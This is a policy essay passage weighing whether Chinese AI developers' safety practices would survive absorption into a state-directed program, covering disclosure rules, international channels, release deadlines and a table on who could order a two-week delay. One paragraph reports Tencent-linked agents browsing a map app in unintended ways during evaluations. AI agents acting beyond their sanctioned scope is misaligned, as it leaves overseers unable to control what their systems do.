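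Shanghai AI Lab is state-backed and has published risk evaluations, so state backing need not end publication. A state-backed laboratory would be more likely to stop publishing if officials declared a particular project secret.

The government may require more disclosure about ordinary products. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of the state planning commission, said that AI developers and operators must be open about safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. If this becomes a binding rule, companies with state funding or a state owner would have less freedom to withhold such information. But the government could exempt its own program, or let companies report to officials instead of the public.

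Companies sometimes disclose a problem only because outsiders noticed it first. Khaleej Times reports that in October 2026 a research team announced it had detected a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during evaluations of other companies' models, but said it had found no deliberate targeting. Tencent has customers and a reputation to protect, so it had more reason to reply than a state laboratory would. Researchers also might not be able to trace a state laboratory's agents back to it.

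International exchange would mostly pass to officials, who already control much of it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a world AI organisation created by China will replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. TC260's Framework 3.0 names such an organisation as a platform for cooperation. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. In an emergency this channel could be more useful than contacts between companies, because officials would have more power to act. It is less suited to comparing test methods, which specialists need to discuss in detail.

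Foreign restrictions would also reduce contact. The United States put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025. According to AI Frontiers, the listing will probably discourage cooperation, even though it does not forbid non-commercial exchanges. Zhipu is already on the list, and other companies would risk being added if they entered a state program. Some exchange might continue through third countries. Singer and colleagues note that Singapore, for example, has worked with BAAI on red-teaming.

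### The case for survival

Nobody appears to have argued in print that these particular pledges would or would not survive absorption into a state-directed program, but several writers on Chinese AI policy support parts of each case.

Some promises might survive because the state has its own interest in AI systems it can control. Samm Sacks (2026) of the think tank New America argues in a column for the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan that China cares about more than protecting the Communist Party. She cites a September report, linked to China's internet regulator, that covers attacks on infrastructure and a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. The report calls for evaluations before deployment, as an American or European safety report might. Singer and colleagues add that Chinese leaders may worry more about an accident at home than one abroad, since China already blocks many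 foreign AI products.

But "control" has several meanings. Webster cites researcher Matt Sheehan's observation that in Xi Jinping's July speech the word covers more than preventing AI systems from going rogue. Sacks acknowledges that the government's pre-release review mainly checks whether models follow censorship rules, and a model that obeys the state completely could still be a highly effective weapon.

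History also counts against this premise. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong. After ChatGPT appeared, for example, Beijing gave companies more regulatory flexibility so that they could catch up. A crash program would probably begin when leaders feared falling behind, which on this account is when they are least inclined to be strict. The state's interest in control is therefore a good reason to expect work on preventing rogue behaviour, but not to expect limits on dangerous uses that the state has chosen.

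A single authority could also hold every company to the same standard. At least among Chinese companies, this would help with the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause, because no domestic competitor could gain by being less careful. Compliance Week (2026) argues that Beijing would need to add little to its current rules, because it has had a checkpoint for releases since 2023. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats China's registration and assessment rules as a foundation for emergency preparedness. Companies take such rules seriously, and Sacks reports that some removed their AI agents from app stores to be sure of complying with new rules on companion chatbots. No safety pledge is known to have had a comparable effect.

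But if the official test in a common standard misses a flaw, every company that relies on the test will miss it too. Foreign competitors also remain outside the standard. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that the people building and regulating China's leading models will not slow down while America improves its own.

A more basic objection is that a government can impose a standard without running the laboratories. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees a highly effective system of evaluations as critical if China is to make frontier AI safer without heavy-handed regulation. Such a system would be easier to run with independent companies than after a merger, when the state would be judging its own work. The benefits of a common standard are therefore a reason to regulate the companies, but give little reason to absorb them.

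The last assumption is that staff would take their habits with them. Yao Shunyu, who once worked at OpenAI and is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, warned in November that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become dangerous. His career shows how easily expertise can move between laboratories. Testing software moves just as easily, and Shanghai AI Lab already uses a British tool.

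Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab doubts there is as much to carry over. According to Mint, she said Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating societal impact as American ones. This is a broad generalisation, and Singer and colleagues describe Chinese scientists who have warned of catastrophic risks for years. Even so, some habits carry over more easily than others, because an engineer in a new laboratory can keep running a familiar test but can't delay a launch without a superior's consent.

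### The case against survival

Arguments that the commitments would not survive are mainly about promises, and arguments that they would are mainly about practices, so both could be right. For example, a state program might test its models more thoroughly than Zhipu does today without being accountable to anyone outside the government.

Its central claim is that the company would no longer decide whether to release a model or stop work on it. A defender of state control could reply that officials might stop more releases than a company would, because they don't depend on sales. There is some evidence for this, as Huang and Li report that Washington's restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos strengthened Chinese regulators' belief that governments must keep a tight grip on powerful AI. But a company that stops because of an order is not keeping its own promise, and the officials who gave the order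 can withdraw it for reasons unrelated to safety.

Critics would also expect the public to stop seeing test results under a state program. Chinese companies publish few results now, and the public knows a fair amount about GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 largely because outside testers could use the models. If a state program withheld both the weights and the API, those testers would have nothing to examine, so the public would lose much more information than the companies' few disclosures suggest.

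A state program set up to beat the United States in AI would probably also face ambitious deadlines from above. Mint reports that in September a top Chinese official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry between the two countries. AI Frontiers concludes that frontier safety is a secondary priority for China, behind AI development and economic growth.

However, companies already face severe deadlines from the market. A state laboratory with secure funding and no domestic competitor could take longer over testing and might do it more carefully. Much would depend on whether leaders judged the program by how it compared with American laboratories or by whether the model was ready. Political deadlines add a danger, because a manager who has promised a minister a working model by a certain date has a strong reason to play down a bad test result.

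### A two-week delay under state direction

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model's weights when its testers find that the model is better at hacking than expected. The developer wants two more weeks to harden it, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3.

| Level | Who could order the delay | Who could overrule it | Who outside would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | The company's managers | The company's board | Everyone, if the company announces it |
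| Assigned tasks | The client agency, or the company if its contract allows | The client agency | Probably nobody, unless there is also a public version |
| Controlling ownership | The managers or the state owner | The state owner | The public might notice a late release but not know who decided |
| Merger | The head of the program | Senior officials | Nobody, unless someone leaked it or a foreign intelligence service found out |

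At the level of support, the state can lengthen the delay more easily than shorten it. A ministry could withhold an export licence after the two weeks ended, but it has no obvious legal power to make an unwilling company publish weights early. Officials could still press the company in private, and a state investor with a few per cent of the shares could complain.

If the company had built the model for an agency, it might deliver the commissioned version on time and delay only the public one. Outsiders would see the company take two extra weeks and think it careful, although the agency was already using the model without the extra safeguards. This would be reasonable if the agency ran the model on a closed network to look for flaws in its own systems, but much less reassuring if it planned to attack other people's systems.

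A controlling owner may never need to give an order. Managers who know the owner can replace them might ask for a three-day delay instead of two weeks, or not ask at all. If they did get a delay, the company could announce it as its own decision, and the public couldn't tell whether the owner had approved, shortened or suggested it.

After a merger there would probably be no public release, so the team would have less need to train the model to refuse strangers' requests. The team might instead use the two weeks to protect the weights from theft and make sure the model obeyed its operators. An engineer who thought the model needed this work would have to persuade the head of the program without a published threshold to cite. Warning the public after a refusal could be a crime if officials adopt the offence for leaking AI technology that The Straits Times reported they were discussing in July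 2026.
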